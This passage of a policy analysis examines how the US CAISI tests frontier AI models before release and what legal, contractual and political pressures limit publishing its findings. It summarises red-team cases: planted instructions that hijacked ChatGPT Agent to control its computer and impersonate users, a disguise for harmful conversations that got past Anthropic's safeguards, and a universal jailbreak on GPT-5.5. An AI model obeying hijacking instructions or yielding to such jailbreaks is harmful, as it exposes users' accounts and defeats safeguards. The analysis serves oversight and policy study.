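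CAISI contributes staff, expertise and a connection to the rest of the government. It runs the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of AI and national security specialists from several agencies, and evaluators from those agencies may take part in the tests. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. Government scientists with the necessary clearance can check whether a model's answer about a nuclear device is right, which a developer's own staff may be unable to do because the right answer is secret.

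Access continues after release, when CAISI can assess the product the public gets. None of NIST's announcements made a model's release depend on passing a test. NIST referred to "voluntary product improvements", which leaves the decision to the company.

### One test from beginning to end

The best-documented test under these agreements is CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer and browses websites for a user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), OpenAI gave CAISI early access, which CAISI used to learn how the system was built. Anthropic involved the testers more gradually, showing them several versions of its classifiers before it released Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1.

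Next, the two sides have to agree on what the testers may do, including which versions they test, where and for how long they run them, and who will see the results. No such plan for a CAISI test is public, so this step is partly an inference from what the testers evidently had. OpenAI does mention that in 2025, after more than a year of working with CAISI on whether its models had dangerous abilities in hacking, chemistry and biology, the two extended the work to security flaws in its products.

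CAISI's team then looked for ways to attack ChatGPT Agent. In July 2025, it found two previously unknown flaws. At first the testers thought that nobody could exploit them, because other protections stood in the way. They later got past those protections by combining the flaws with planted instructions that hijacked the agent. The combined attack worked about half the time. It could have let a skilled attacker control the computer that the agent was using and pose as the user on websites where that user had logged in. (CAISI used ChatGPT Agent itself to help find the flaws.)

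The testers reported their findings to OpenAI immediately, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Anthropic patched some weaknesses, but the testers also found a way of disguising harmful conversations that worked so generally that Anthropic rebuilt part of its safeguards instead of blocking that one method.

The last step was to decide what to tell the public. OpenAI and Anthropic published their accounts on 12 September 2025. CAISI followed on 25 September with a three-paragraph notice, NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025). It doesn't name the products or describe any flaws, and it refers readers to the companies' blog posts for the findings. Five days later, CAISI published its 69-page report on DeepSeek.

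OpenAI's account is much more candid than the vague sentence about the invented model Juniper. It names the product, gives a success rate and explains what an attacker could have done. Anthropic describes five kinds of finding but gives no rates, and it credits "government red-teamers" without separating the Americans from the British. In both cases the developer wrote the account, and CAISI vouched for it only by pointing to it. Nobody has disclosed who chose this arrangement. CAISI may have been required to leave publication to the companies, or it may have been content to do so.

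The example is also only partly a pre-release test. CAISI had early access, but it attacked the system after the launch. An outside expert with a paid account might have found the same flaws, though without CAISI's head start in understanding the design. Neither CAISI nor a developer has yet published an account this detailed of what CAISI found in 2025 or 2026 when testing an American model before its release.

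### What might stop CAISI from publishing

Suppose CAISI wants to publish one sentence saying that Juniper completed 31 of 50 hacking tasks and refused none. Several kinds of rules could prevent this, and they differ in whose secrets they protect and for how long.

**The agreement's own terms.** A confidentiality clause would be the most direct obstacle. Such clauses usually define what counts as confidential and often let the owner of the information read a draft before publication. Much then depends on what the owner may do with the draft. If Juniper's developer may only remove trade secrets, it could strike out a description of its safeguards but would have trouble striking out the score. If CAISI needs its consent, it can strike out anything. The public record settles few of these points:

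| Term | On record? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Access before and after release | Yes | NIST in 2024, NIST in 2026 |
| Versions with weaker or no safeguards | Yes, as a frequent practice but not as a duty | NIST, Anthropic |
| Tests in classified settings | Yes | NIST |
| Feedback to the developer | Yes | NIST, NIST |
| Confidentiality clause | No, but very likely | Companies share unreleased products and internal papers |
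| Developer's right to review drafts | No, but some review is likely | Common practice in joint research |
| Developer's right to block a report | No | None |
| Developer's right to end access | No clause is public | Inferred from the voluntary nature of the agreements |
| CAISI's duty to publish | No | None |

The 2024 versions of the agreements can't have banned all publication, because the American and British institutes published reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 late that year. The institutes may have needed the companies' permission. A company that may stop cooperating at any time hardly needs a clause letting it end access, and CAISI knows this when it decides what to write.

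**The Trade Secrets Act** (18 U.S.C. 1905) applies whatever the agreements contain. Under the Act, a federal employee commits a crime by disclosing certain business information learned on the job, unless another law authorises the disclosure. This includes trade secrets and, more broadly, a company's "processes, operations, style of work, or apparatus". The penalty is a fine, up to a year in prison, or both, plus mandatory dismissal. Prosecutors rarely use the Act, but the Supreme Court made clear in *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979) that a company that learns of a planned disclosure can ask a court to stop it.

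The Act gives an employee good reason to keep quiet about how Juniper's safeguards work, but it is less certain that it gives one for withholding the score. Before release, competitors could learn from the score that a model exists and roughly how good it is, which a company could plausibly treat as a business secret. After release, there is much less to protect, because any customer can give Juniper the same kind of tasks. The reason to keep quiet remains stronger for a version with its safeguards removed, because customers can't get that one.

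**Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act** covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information "obtained from a person", which includes companies. It lets an agency refuse a request for this information, but doesn't by itself forbid CAISI from publishing it on its own initiative. That prohibition comes from the Trade Secrets Act, which courts have read as covering at least as much as Exemption 4 does.

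In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and the government has assured the owner that it will stay private. So a promise of confidentiality in a testing agreement could help CAISI refuse other people's requests for the information, as well as binding CAISI itself.

Exemption 4 may not cover Juniper's score, because CAISI produced the score itself, using the developer's model, and didn't obtain it from the developer. Courts have generally held that the exemption doesn't cover an agency's own analysis unless releasing it would reveal what the company supplied. A requester could therefore argue that CAISI must release the score, even if it may black out the settings and the description of the safeguards around it. No court seems to have decided this question for an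 AI model.

In October 2026, officials cited the exemption and two others to withhold 28 records naming organisations cleared for early access to a model, on the ground that the names came from confidential customer lists, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). Companies also have a kind of review right that doesn't depend on the agreements. Under a 1987 executive order, an agency considering releasing a company's confidential information in response to a request must normally notify the company and let it object. That procedure doesn't cover a report that CAISI writes on its own initiative.

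Federal laboratories such as NIST often work with companies under cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs). The laboratory contributes people, services or equipment but no money, and the company contributes its own resources. The statute, 15 U.S.C. 3710a, forbids disclosure of trade secrets and confidential commercial information that the company supplied, with no time limit. The laboratory's director may also protect information produced by the joint work for up to five years, if it would have counted as confidential had the company supplied it.

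The five-year provision closes the gap in Exemption 4. If Juniper's developer had signed a CRADA, NIST could argue that the provision covers the score, even though CAISI produced it. Five years is longer than the commercial life of almost any leading model. But the provision uses the word "may", so the director can choose whether to keep the score secret.

The statute on cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs) probably doesn't apply to the OpenAI and Anthropic agreements. NIST used a CRADA for its AI Safety Institute Consortium, but both the 2024 announcement and the 2026 spokesperson referred to memoranda. That isn't quite conclusive, because the statute defines a CRADA by what the parties exchange, not by its title, and a memorandum about joint testing could come close to the definition. Whether the statute applies to the three newer agreements is an open question.

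**Classification.** A classified result is the government's secret and not the company's, so the developer can't release CAISI from it by giving permission. Under Executive Order 13526, the general rulebook since 2009, an authorised official may classify information that the government owns, produces or controls if its disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security. The permitted subjects include weapons of mass destruction and technology related to national security. The order also forbids officials to classify something in order to spare an organisation embarrassment or to restrain competition. (Nuclear weapons information has a stricter regime of its own, under the Atomic Energy Act.)

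CAISI's agreements allow classified testing but don't make every result classified. The centre has repeatedly published American models' scores on hacking tests as comparisons in its reports on Chinese models, so a score like Juniper's is evidently not inherently secret. That reasoning doesn't extend to details about biological or nuclear weapons, or to tests under the June 2026 executive order. The Brennan Center, a legal research institute, describes the order's classified benchmarking as the joint responsibility of two other agencies and the Treasury.

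CAISI therefore has good legal reasons to say nothing about Juniper before its release. Ten months after release, those reasons are much weaker, at least for a score that any customer could reproduce. If CAISI is still silent then, the most likely explanations are a term in the agreement or its own choice. Even results that depend on special access can sometimes be published. CAISI published its comparison of GLM-5.2 with American models stripped of their outer safeguards, presumably with the developers' agreement.

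### The case for confidentiality

Secrecy is easiest to defend when it covers flaws that nobody has fixed yet. If CAISI had published its attack on ChatGPT Agent on the day it worked, criminals could have used it against people who had trusted the agent with their accounts. Computer security researchers ordinarily tell the developer first, and often give the company 90 days before they publish. This practice also limits how long secrecy is justified, because there is much less to protect once the flaw is fixed. OpenAI fixed the flaws in one business day, and the public heard about them within about two months.

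Safeguards can take longer to repair than software. When Anthropic published its account, it was still using one of the testers' attacks, which an automated system had produced, to improve its defences. Such an attack may also work on older versions of a model or on another company's product, so one developer's repair doesn't make it safe to publish the full method. CAISI could still report that it had bypassed the safeguards and how long it took to find the attack.

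Protecting trade secrets is also a legitimate reason for confidentiality, though people in the industry can stretch the term to cover almost anything. A competitor could save months of work by reading how Anthropic's classifiers are built. The list of prohibited requests is sensitive for security reasons as well, because an attacker could use it to see exactly what the company checks for. These reasons are weaker for a bare test result. A company may not want people to know that its model completed 31 of 50 hacking tasks, but a competitor can't use that score to build anything.

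Some test details are dangerous to publish, no matter who owns them. The questions in a biological weapons test can point to the steps that a novice would find hardest, and correct answers are more dangerous still, so testers have good reason to withhold both. A percentage reveals far less. When CAISI tested DeepSeek, it reported how often a model complied with malicious requests without publishing the replies. The danger is therefore a better reason to leave details out of a report than to publish no report.

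The broadest argument for confidentiality is that it gets the government better access. Anthropic writes that deeper access let testers find more sophisticated weaknesses. OpenAI similarly writes that British testers used non-public tools to find failures that an outsider would have had much more trouble finding. UK AISI describes the purpose of such work as teaching governments about the risks and helping developers strengthen their systems, neither of which requires a public report. If a developer expected every internal paper and failed prototype to be made public, its lawyers would advise it to share as little as possible, and CAISI would be left testing much the same product as any paying customer.

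The companies are describing an arrangement that suits them, but testers with more access quite plausibly do find more problems. How much secrecy developers need to keep sharing is less clear. It might be enough for the institutes to keep prototypes, internal documents and unfixed flaws confidential and publish the main results after release. The institutes published results in 2024, and both companies later renewed their agreements, though they may well have approved those reports first.

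## How the risk of losing access can hold back publication

If CAISI never publishes how Juniper, the invented closed model, did on its 50 hacking tasks, a rule may forbid it, or CAISI may be holding back so that the developer will let it test the next model. These two reasons leave different evidence.

Some private testers' contracts restrict publication outright. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reprints excerpts from agreements with outside organisations that test its models before release. One excerpt requires the tester to submit any publication to OpenAI "for review and approval in writing". Another lets researchers publish non-commercial work without approval, but only if the results come from the publicly available version of the model.

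Under that second clause, Juniper's testers would still need permission to publish their score after the launch, because they got it from an earlier version. They could rerun the 50 tasks on the public version and publish that result. This wouldn't work for results from a version without safeguards, but the duty of confidentiality ends after two years for anything that isn't a trade secret. OpenAI lists its work with CAISI and UK AISI separately, so the institutes' terms may differ.

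### Why self-restraint leaves little trace

Testers may hold back findings without a written clause or a threat, because they know the developer controls access to its next model. This self-restraint is harder to detect than a confidentiality clause, which a records request, a lawsuit or a leak can reveal. A manager may cut the most critical finding from a draft, sincerely believing that it needs more work. A team that expects trouble over a developer's safeguards may also decide much earlier to measure something else, so it never produces a finding that could be suppressed.

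Counting past withdrawals of access doesn't help much in judging whether testers hold back findings for fear of losing it. There would be no withdrawals either if developers were never willing to cut testers off or if testers were afraid enough to avoid provoking them.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outsiders can rarely tell from public information whether anyone softened or withheld a negative finding. Developers usually grant deeper access through individually negotiated contracts, which the public rarely sees. Developers can also influence when a tester publishes and what the test covers.

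Evidence that a government tester held back findings could still emerge. A former employee might talk, or an early draft might turn out to be much harsher than the published report. Outside researchers might also find an obvious weakness in a model soon after its release, even though the tester had examined the model and had not publicly reported the weakness. But the tester may have missed it, or may have told only the developer.

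### A simple calculation

A short formula helps show when fear of losing access should matter. Suppose a tester has an unfavourable finding about a closed model and is free to publish it. Publishing brings the tester a benefit *b*, such as credibility or the satisfaction of having warned people. It also adds *p* to the chance that the developer permanently ends access.

Each later round of access, say one new model, is worth *v* to the tester. The tester gives the next round a weight *d*, between 0 and 1, compared with the present. The round after that gets *d*², the following one *d*³, and so on. All the later rounds together are worth *v*(*d* + *d*² + *d*³ + …), which equals *v*·*d*/(1−*d*). So the tester publishes if

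*b* > *p* · *v* · *d*/(1−*d*)

Suppose, for illustration, that *b* = 10, *v* = 4 and *d* = 0.8. Later access is then worth 4 × 0.8/0.2 = 16, and the tester publishes as long as it thinks the chance of withdrawal, *p*, is below 10/16, or 0.625. With *d* = 0.9, later access is worth 36 and the threshold drops to about 0.28. A tester that cares more about its long-term work is therefore easier to silence, which is a problem because most people would want that kind of tester.

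Other changes to the assumptions matter just as much:

| Assumptions (all invented, with *b* = 10) | Value of the access at stake | Tester publishes if *p* is below |
|---|---|---|
| *v* = 4, *d* = 0.8 | 16 | 0.625 |
| *v* = 4, *d* = 0.9 | 36 | 0.28 |
| *v* = 4, *d* = 0.9, and access has a 20% chance per round of ending anyway | 10.3 | 0.97 |
| *v* = 4, *d* = 0.9, and the developer relents after three rounds | 9.8 | any value |
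| *d* = 0.8, and four other developers follow the first (*v* = 20) | 80 | 0.125 |

If access is likely to end for some unrelated reason, the tester has less to lose by publishing. If the developer would withhold access for only three rounds, the tester gains more from publishing than it loses, even when punishment is certain. The tester has a much stronger reason to hold back if other developers would also withdraw access, which they might, since each of them can see how the tester treated the first.

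The formula allows only publication or silence, but a tester can also publish a milder report. Suppose, with *d* = 0.8, that a full report brings a benefit of 10 and a 0.4 chance of losing access. Its net value is 10 − 0.4 × 16, or 3.6. A version that omits the developer's name brings a benefit of only 6 but a 0.1 chance of losing access, so its net value is 6 − 0.1 × 16, or 4.4. Both are better than silence, and the tester picks the milder one. Fear of losing access may therefore lead to more bland reports than missing ones, and anyone who only counts reports will overlook this effect.

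Withholding a result can also be the right decision for the public. If early access lets CAISI get dangerous flaws fixed before release, giving up that access to publish one embarrassing score would do the public more harm than good. But *b* is the benefit to the tester, so what Juniper's users would gain from a warning counts only as far as the tester cares about it.

The tester might also see no benefit in publishing. A government laboratory could consider its job done once it has briefed ministers and the developer. In that case *b* is zero, and the laboratory would stay silent even if no company ever withdrew access, so we can't conclude from silence alone that fear of withdrawal caused it.

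### Why a downloaded model changes the sum

CAISI risked almost no future access by criticising DeepSeek. To keep CAISI from downloading its next model, DeepSeek would have had to withhold the weights from everybody and give up the users and attention that open releases bring. If the probability *p* of losing access is 0.01 and later access is worth 36, the expected loss from publishing is 0.36, compared with a benefit of 10.

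DeepSeek still released V4 as an open model in April 2026, about seven months after CAISI's report, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

A tester would lose more by publishing criticism if it helped persuade a developer to stop releasing weights. A Chinese company might lose interest in open releases if Western bans drove away most of its foreign users, or Beijing might decide that open releases help hostile testers. CAISI would then have to test later models through a paid service. But one more report is unlikely to determine whether the releases stop, and the loss would fall on every user, so a single tester has little reason to hold back. It has more reason if it accepts private access to an open-weight model before release, because the developer can refuse access to the next model.

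Released closed models fall in between, because CAISI still relies on developers for versions with fewer safeguards. It needed such versions for its report on GLM-5.2, so even a report on a Chinese model can depend on American companies' goodwill.

### Would a company cut off its own government?

There are good reasons to think that *p* is small for CAISI. The American government is a large customer. The Intercept sued for records of the military's dealings with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, and *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes those dealings as a close relationship.

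The government can also hurt a company that displeases it. By April 2026 the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and a court had declined to limit the label temporarily while it considered the case, Transformer reported. The restrictions on foreigners' use of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 followed in June. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A White House official denied that the White House approves private companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC story. A company in this position would take a considerable risk by ending its work with a federal laboratory over one bad report.

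But CAISI doesn't hold these powers itself. It is a small office without a permanent head, and the people who sign military contracts or restrict exports may not care whether it gets its next model. A company can also satisfy one agency while giving another no access. In April 2026 the National Security Agency was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos Preview, while CISA, the agency that protects civilian networks, reportedly lacked access. A developer with allies in the White House might even get CAISI's superiors to stop it from publishing.

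A developer could also reduce access without openly withdrawing it, by delivering the model a week before launch instead of a month, or by leaving out the version without safeguards. Either step could have an innocent explanation, such as a tight schedule, and neither side would need to announce it. A tester therefore has more reason to expect slightly worse access next time than the permanent break in the formula, which is the least likely form of withdrawal. Slightly worse access would be a smaller loss, but the developer would risk much less by imposing it.

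An open break with its testers would damage the company's reputation, especially just after a critical report, because people would assume the company had something to hide. OpenAI and Anthropic may be particularly sensitive to this as they prepare for possible stock market listings. The prospect of a listing also makes a critical report more harmful to them, so they have more reason both to keep their testers and to influence what the testers publish.

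There is some evidence that withholding a model from a government tester can hurt a company's reputation. When Anthropic kept a model from UK AISI in September 2026, Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported fears in Britain that only the US government would get to review the most advanced models. It also reported that Anthropic had promised "wide-ranging access" to an institute that had reviewed cybersecurity incidents at OpenAI. That promise may have been unrelated to the criticism, but it shows how a company that withholds a model from one tester can point to its openness with another.

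### Cases of refused, delayed and narrowed access

The oldest well-known case is from Britain. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading developers agreed that governments should help test new models before release. In April 2024, Politico reported that most of the large companies had still not given the British institute such access. The institute was new, had no track record and was asking for something valuable. The companies can't have been punishing it for its evaluation results, because it didn't publish any until May.

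The test of GPT-5.5 in April 2026 is an example of narrowed access. According to Transformer, UK AISI's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a method that gets a model to answer many kinds of forbidden requests. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem before launch and that its own outside testing campaigns supported this. UK AISI could not properly test whether the final safeguards worked, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's claims about the released version.

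That case is also evidence against a high value of *p*. The jailbreak was an unfavourable finding about a named American model, and it became public almost at once. Five months later, the White House asked OpenAI not to share new models with the British until American officials had tested them. It would probably not have made that request if OpenAI had already ended British access.

The best-documented refusal came that September. On the 1st, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, a model with relaxed safeguards, to approved partners only. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, cited a Financial Times report that UK AISI had not received the model, though similar American organisations had. It was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release testing.

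Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, had asked both Anthropic and OpenAI to wait for an American review before giving their models to the UK AI Security Institute for testing. For the previous two weeks, this had looked like a company's decision to drop a tester. A senior official explained the policy to Politico by saying "because they're American companies", according to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. The White House said it wanted to secure American systems before partners got the models, as Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) also reported.

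Anthropic had said in its launch announcement that it was working with the government to widen access at home and abroad. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) counts two refusals by Anthropic within a month, though Stan's article names only Mythos 5.1.

The restriction didn't last. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said UK AISI would keep its early access. He was "very confident" that it could test the latest models, but when asked whether the arrangement would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, 2026).

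Nobody has shown that a developer withdrew a government tester's access because of something the tester published. The September case is the closest to a real withdrawal, and its reported cause was a government request. It shows that an agreement with a developer may not protect a tester from a third party. If UK AISI now thinks Washington could end its access at any time, whatever it publishes, the table suggests it should publish more boldly. That doesn't follow if UK AISI thinks Washington will react to what it publishes.

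### What developers asked of private evaluators

Developers' talks with private evaluators in 2026 are much better evidence of what developers want. The talks were about "embedded" evaluators, who work inside a company with access to its systems, staff and documents similar to an employee's.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later. On 13 October, Reuters reported that both companies had meanwhile sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The story, which BNN Bloomberg carried as *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), relied on two unnamed people who knew about the discussions.

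According to those people, the companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to competitors. Ideas under discussion included having company staff watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two laboratories at once. Another person, who knew about earlier dealings with the laboratories, described a harder problem, which is that companies may regard as secret the same information a reader needs to judge a model's risk. This leads to arguments and redactions. For instance, if Juniper's safeguards fail because of an unusual design choice, the evaluators can't explain the failure without revealing the design.

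According to Stan's (2026) summary of the Reuters report, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, both companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October, but Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by 8 October. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish. It kept a right to review and sign off on reports by new firms while those firms learned how its models worked.

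Under Anthropic's arrangement, a new firm has to earn the right to publish freely, and Anthropic decides when it has done so. An unfavourable early report could put at risk both the firm's access and its chance of earning that right. This gives the firm extra reason to be careful while it is still forming its habits, an effect Anthropic may not intend.

OpenAI told Reuters that it didn't want to approve whole reports. It said it usually removed secret details and that evaluators could tell readers when it had made large cuts. This was milder than the contract wording it had published eleven months earlier, which required written approval before any publication. According to a contract Reuters also saw, laboratories already using it let reviewers publish confidential details without the company's consent, so some developers had apparently given reviewers far more freedom than Anthropic and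 OpenAI were offering in early October.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the main terms Apollo announced. A team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

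Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Readers would then know where information is missing, but the report could still omit an employee's warning.

Under the other agreements, METR may set its own priorities within one agreed training run and search it for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests may have missed, while Goodfire will write mainly for OpenAI's researchers but publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's work looks much like ordinary contracting. He praises the choice of evaluators but argues that their access falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

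### How far this applies to a government body

The Reuters story is about formal control, which a contract can grant or refuse. It doesn't report that Anthropic or OpenAI had threatened to cut off an evaluator for publishing. It shows that developers care a lot about what testers publish and press for control when they have the stronger position, but not how a tester behaves when nothing forbids publication.

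Private evaluators are also easier to replace than CAISI. A developer can choose among several, and often pays for the work. OpenAI offers all its outside assessors compensation, which some decline, and says that payment never depends on the results. Even so, an evaluator that loses a developer's trust may lose income as well as access. CAISI is funded by Congress, and an American developer can't choose a friendlier federal testing centre. It could, however, let CAISI's access dwindle and cite its private evaluators' work instead.

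The benefit of publishing probably differs too. METR and Apollo need a reputation for independence, which they earn mostly through published work, while CAISI can serve the government without publishing anything. CAISI has less to fear from developers than a private evaluator does, but it may also have less to gain by publishing against their wishes. The size of each effect is unknown, so it is unclear whether CAISI is more or less restrained overall than private evaluators.

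UK AISI is closer to the private evaluators in one respect, because the British government has less power over American companies than the US government does. But the institute has public money and a large staff, and developers value its technical help, so they have a reason to tolerate some criticism, as OpenAI apparently did over GPT-5.5.

### Contract terms that would weaken the restraint

A tester and a developer could settle the right to publish before testing begins. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes that evaluators publish detailed reports at least once a quarter, covering findings, evidence, limitations and any recommendations the developer has not yet carried out. The terms of access, security and independence would also be fixed in advance.

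If CAISI had a regular duty to report on every model it tested, Juniper's developer could not treat the report as an unfriendly decision by CAISI, and a missing report would be conspicuous. But the developer might refuse to sign an agreement, or sign one and share less. Testers would then lose some access before the first test, rather than after publication as they now fear. A fixed timetable could also force testers to publish before they understood their results.

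The developer would still need a chance to protect real secrets, so the proposal would give it access to each report before publication and a narrow right to redact sensitive information. The evaluators would keep editorial control and say whether any redaction was material to their conclusions. OpenAI's terms with Apollo are similar. Brundage and colleagues would also let companies correct factual errors, and suggest that boards, and in some cases regulators, could receive the full text when the public gets a shorter one.

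Narrow redaction is hard to apply because somebody must decide whether a disputed passage is a secret or just embarrassing. If the developer decides, it can read "sensitive" broadly and regain much of its old control over what gets published. If the evaluators decide, the developer has to trust them with information that could help a competitor. An independent referee would avoid both problems, but would also have to see the disputed passage, and settling a dispute could take longer than the few weeks before a launch.

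A third useful term would stop the developer from ending access during a review, or guarantee access for a certain number of models. In the earlier example with *d* = 0.9, guaranteeing access for the next four rounds would reduce the value of the access at stake from 36 to 23.6, so the tester would publish at any *p* below 0.42 instead of 0.28. With *d* = 0.8, the same guarantee would reduce that value to 6.6, which is less than the benefit of publishing, so the tester would publish whatever the risk.

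Such a guarantee would need an exception for testers who leak or mishandle a model, and a developer might try to use that exception to get out of the guarantee. The developer could also make access worse without breaking the contract. METR and Redwood Research spent six days on site at OpenAI investigating an incident in the summer of 2026, but could not query the model involved or directly access relevant infrastructure data, Charnock and colleagues report. They suggest that a developer should give evaluators whatever they ask for unless it has a specific reason to refuse, and that it should tell them the reason.

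These terms have drawbacks for developers even when everyone behaves well. Evaluators on site take up engineers' time, and they may come across secrets unrelated to their work or uncover misconduct that leads to lawsuits. Charnock and colleagues suggest vetting and supervising evaluators, giving them separate work areas, and requiring a waiting period before they can join a competitor. But waiting periods would shrink an already small pool of experts, and employees may be less frank with an evaluator while a supervisor listens.

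Standard terms could make agreements easier to negotiate and make it harder for one company to insist on special treatment. Brundage and colleagues also want standard terms to stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. But outsiders would have to be able to read the terms. The American government, by contrast, lets only participating companies see the details of its voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

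Legislation could go further than a contract. As *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) points out, independent evaluation currently depends on a few companies' goodwill. Illinois will require annual outside audits of large developers from 2028. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER AI Act, would require an assessment every six months by organisations licensed through the Commerce Department. California's law of September 2026 sets up a system for recognising evaluators but doesn't oblige developers to use them.

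If a company must hire an auditor but can choose which one, an auditor that publishes a harsh report may lose the next contract to a more lenient competitor. A law that named CAISI as the tester would remove that risk for CAISI, but it would also end the voluntary system under which CAISI now works.

No contract with a developer would allow CAISI to publish classified results, and none would have bound the White House in September 2026. A contract with UK AISI might have given Anthropic a reason to refuse a request, but Anthropic would still have had to obey a lawful order.

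## Political direction as a competing explanation

CAISI is part of the same executive branch that in September 2026 asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold their models from British testers. Its superiors can decide what it tests and publishes, regardless of what a developer has agreed to. They put some of their wishes in writing in 2025, but most of what they told CAISI in 2026 became public only through news reports.

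### CAISI's written instructions

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) sets out CAISI's job. In it, Lutnick complained that others had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and promised that CAISI would "evaluate and enhance" American innovation, two tasks that are awkward for a tester to combine.

Lutnick gave CAISI nearly the same list of duties that appears on NIST's page today. It included checks for backdoors and foreign influence only in adversaries' systems. He also told CAISI to defend American technology abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation". He didn't mention publishing evaluations of any models.

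Seven weeks later, the White House used the U.S. government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) to ask CAISI to study Chinese frontier models and, "as appropriate", publish evaluations of how closely they follow the Chinese Communist Party's talking points and censorship. The request covers political bias, but not the hacking skill, running costs or resistance to hijacking that took up much of the DeepSeek report. The words "as appropriate" also leave CAISI's superiors free to decide against publishing.

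The plan gives a different reason for testing American models. According to IAPP's *White House unveils AI Action Plan*, America leads in AI, so the dangers of its frontier models are probably a preview of what adversaries will soon have, and the government wants to understand those dangers early. The policy group ARI explains that CAISI is to lead the work with agencies that specialise in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* (Bullock, 2025) praises this part of the plan. But the White House did not ask CAISI to publish its findings.

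These documents support a mild version of the political explanation. Officials asked for public reports on Chinese models but not on American ones, though they didn't tell CAISI to keep its American findings secret. The difference may also reflect access, since officials could have written the same instructions in the plan because they expected American developers to insist on confidentiality.

### A dismissed director and a deleted page

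In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had just left Anthropic, to lead CAISI. He held the post for four days. A department official told The Daily Signal only that the department wanted to go in a different direction. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the White House had intervened, which observers attributed partly to its antipathy towards Anthropic. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose". Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, had run the energy department's Office of Science during Trump's first term.

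Burns's dismissal is good evidence that the White House was willing to intervene in a small technical office. It doesn't help much in explaining what the office published, because nobody has reported that Burns wanted to publish more than his superiors did.

Anthropic's Mythos Preview model had made the administration more worried about cyberattacks. In late April, the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cybersecurity policy for the White House, met technology companies and their trade groups to discuss such models. The office was also considering a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety tests of AI that government agencies use, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). So when CAISI announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May, other officials were already discussing who else might do the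 testing.

Within a week the Commerce Department had taken down its web page about the three agreements. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that visitors on 11 May got an error message and that the link later led to CAISI's own site. The department gave no reason. Deleting the page would have done little to keep the agreements secret, because the press had already covered the announcement. Someone may have objected to CAISI taking the lead, or the page may have been removed by mistake during a website change.

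### The June order and the halt

On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. They had to consult the Commerce Department, through NIST's director, but the order doesn't mention CAISI. The NSA's director decides which models are advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models", in consultation with several listed officials, none of them from Commerce.

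The same bodies were to design a voluntary framework for early access. Developers could let the government examine a covered model for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners, under "appropriate" confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements.

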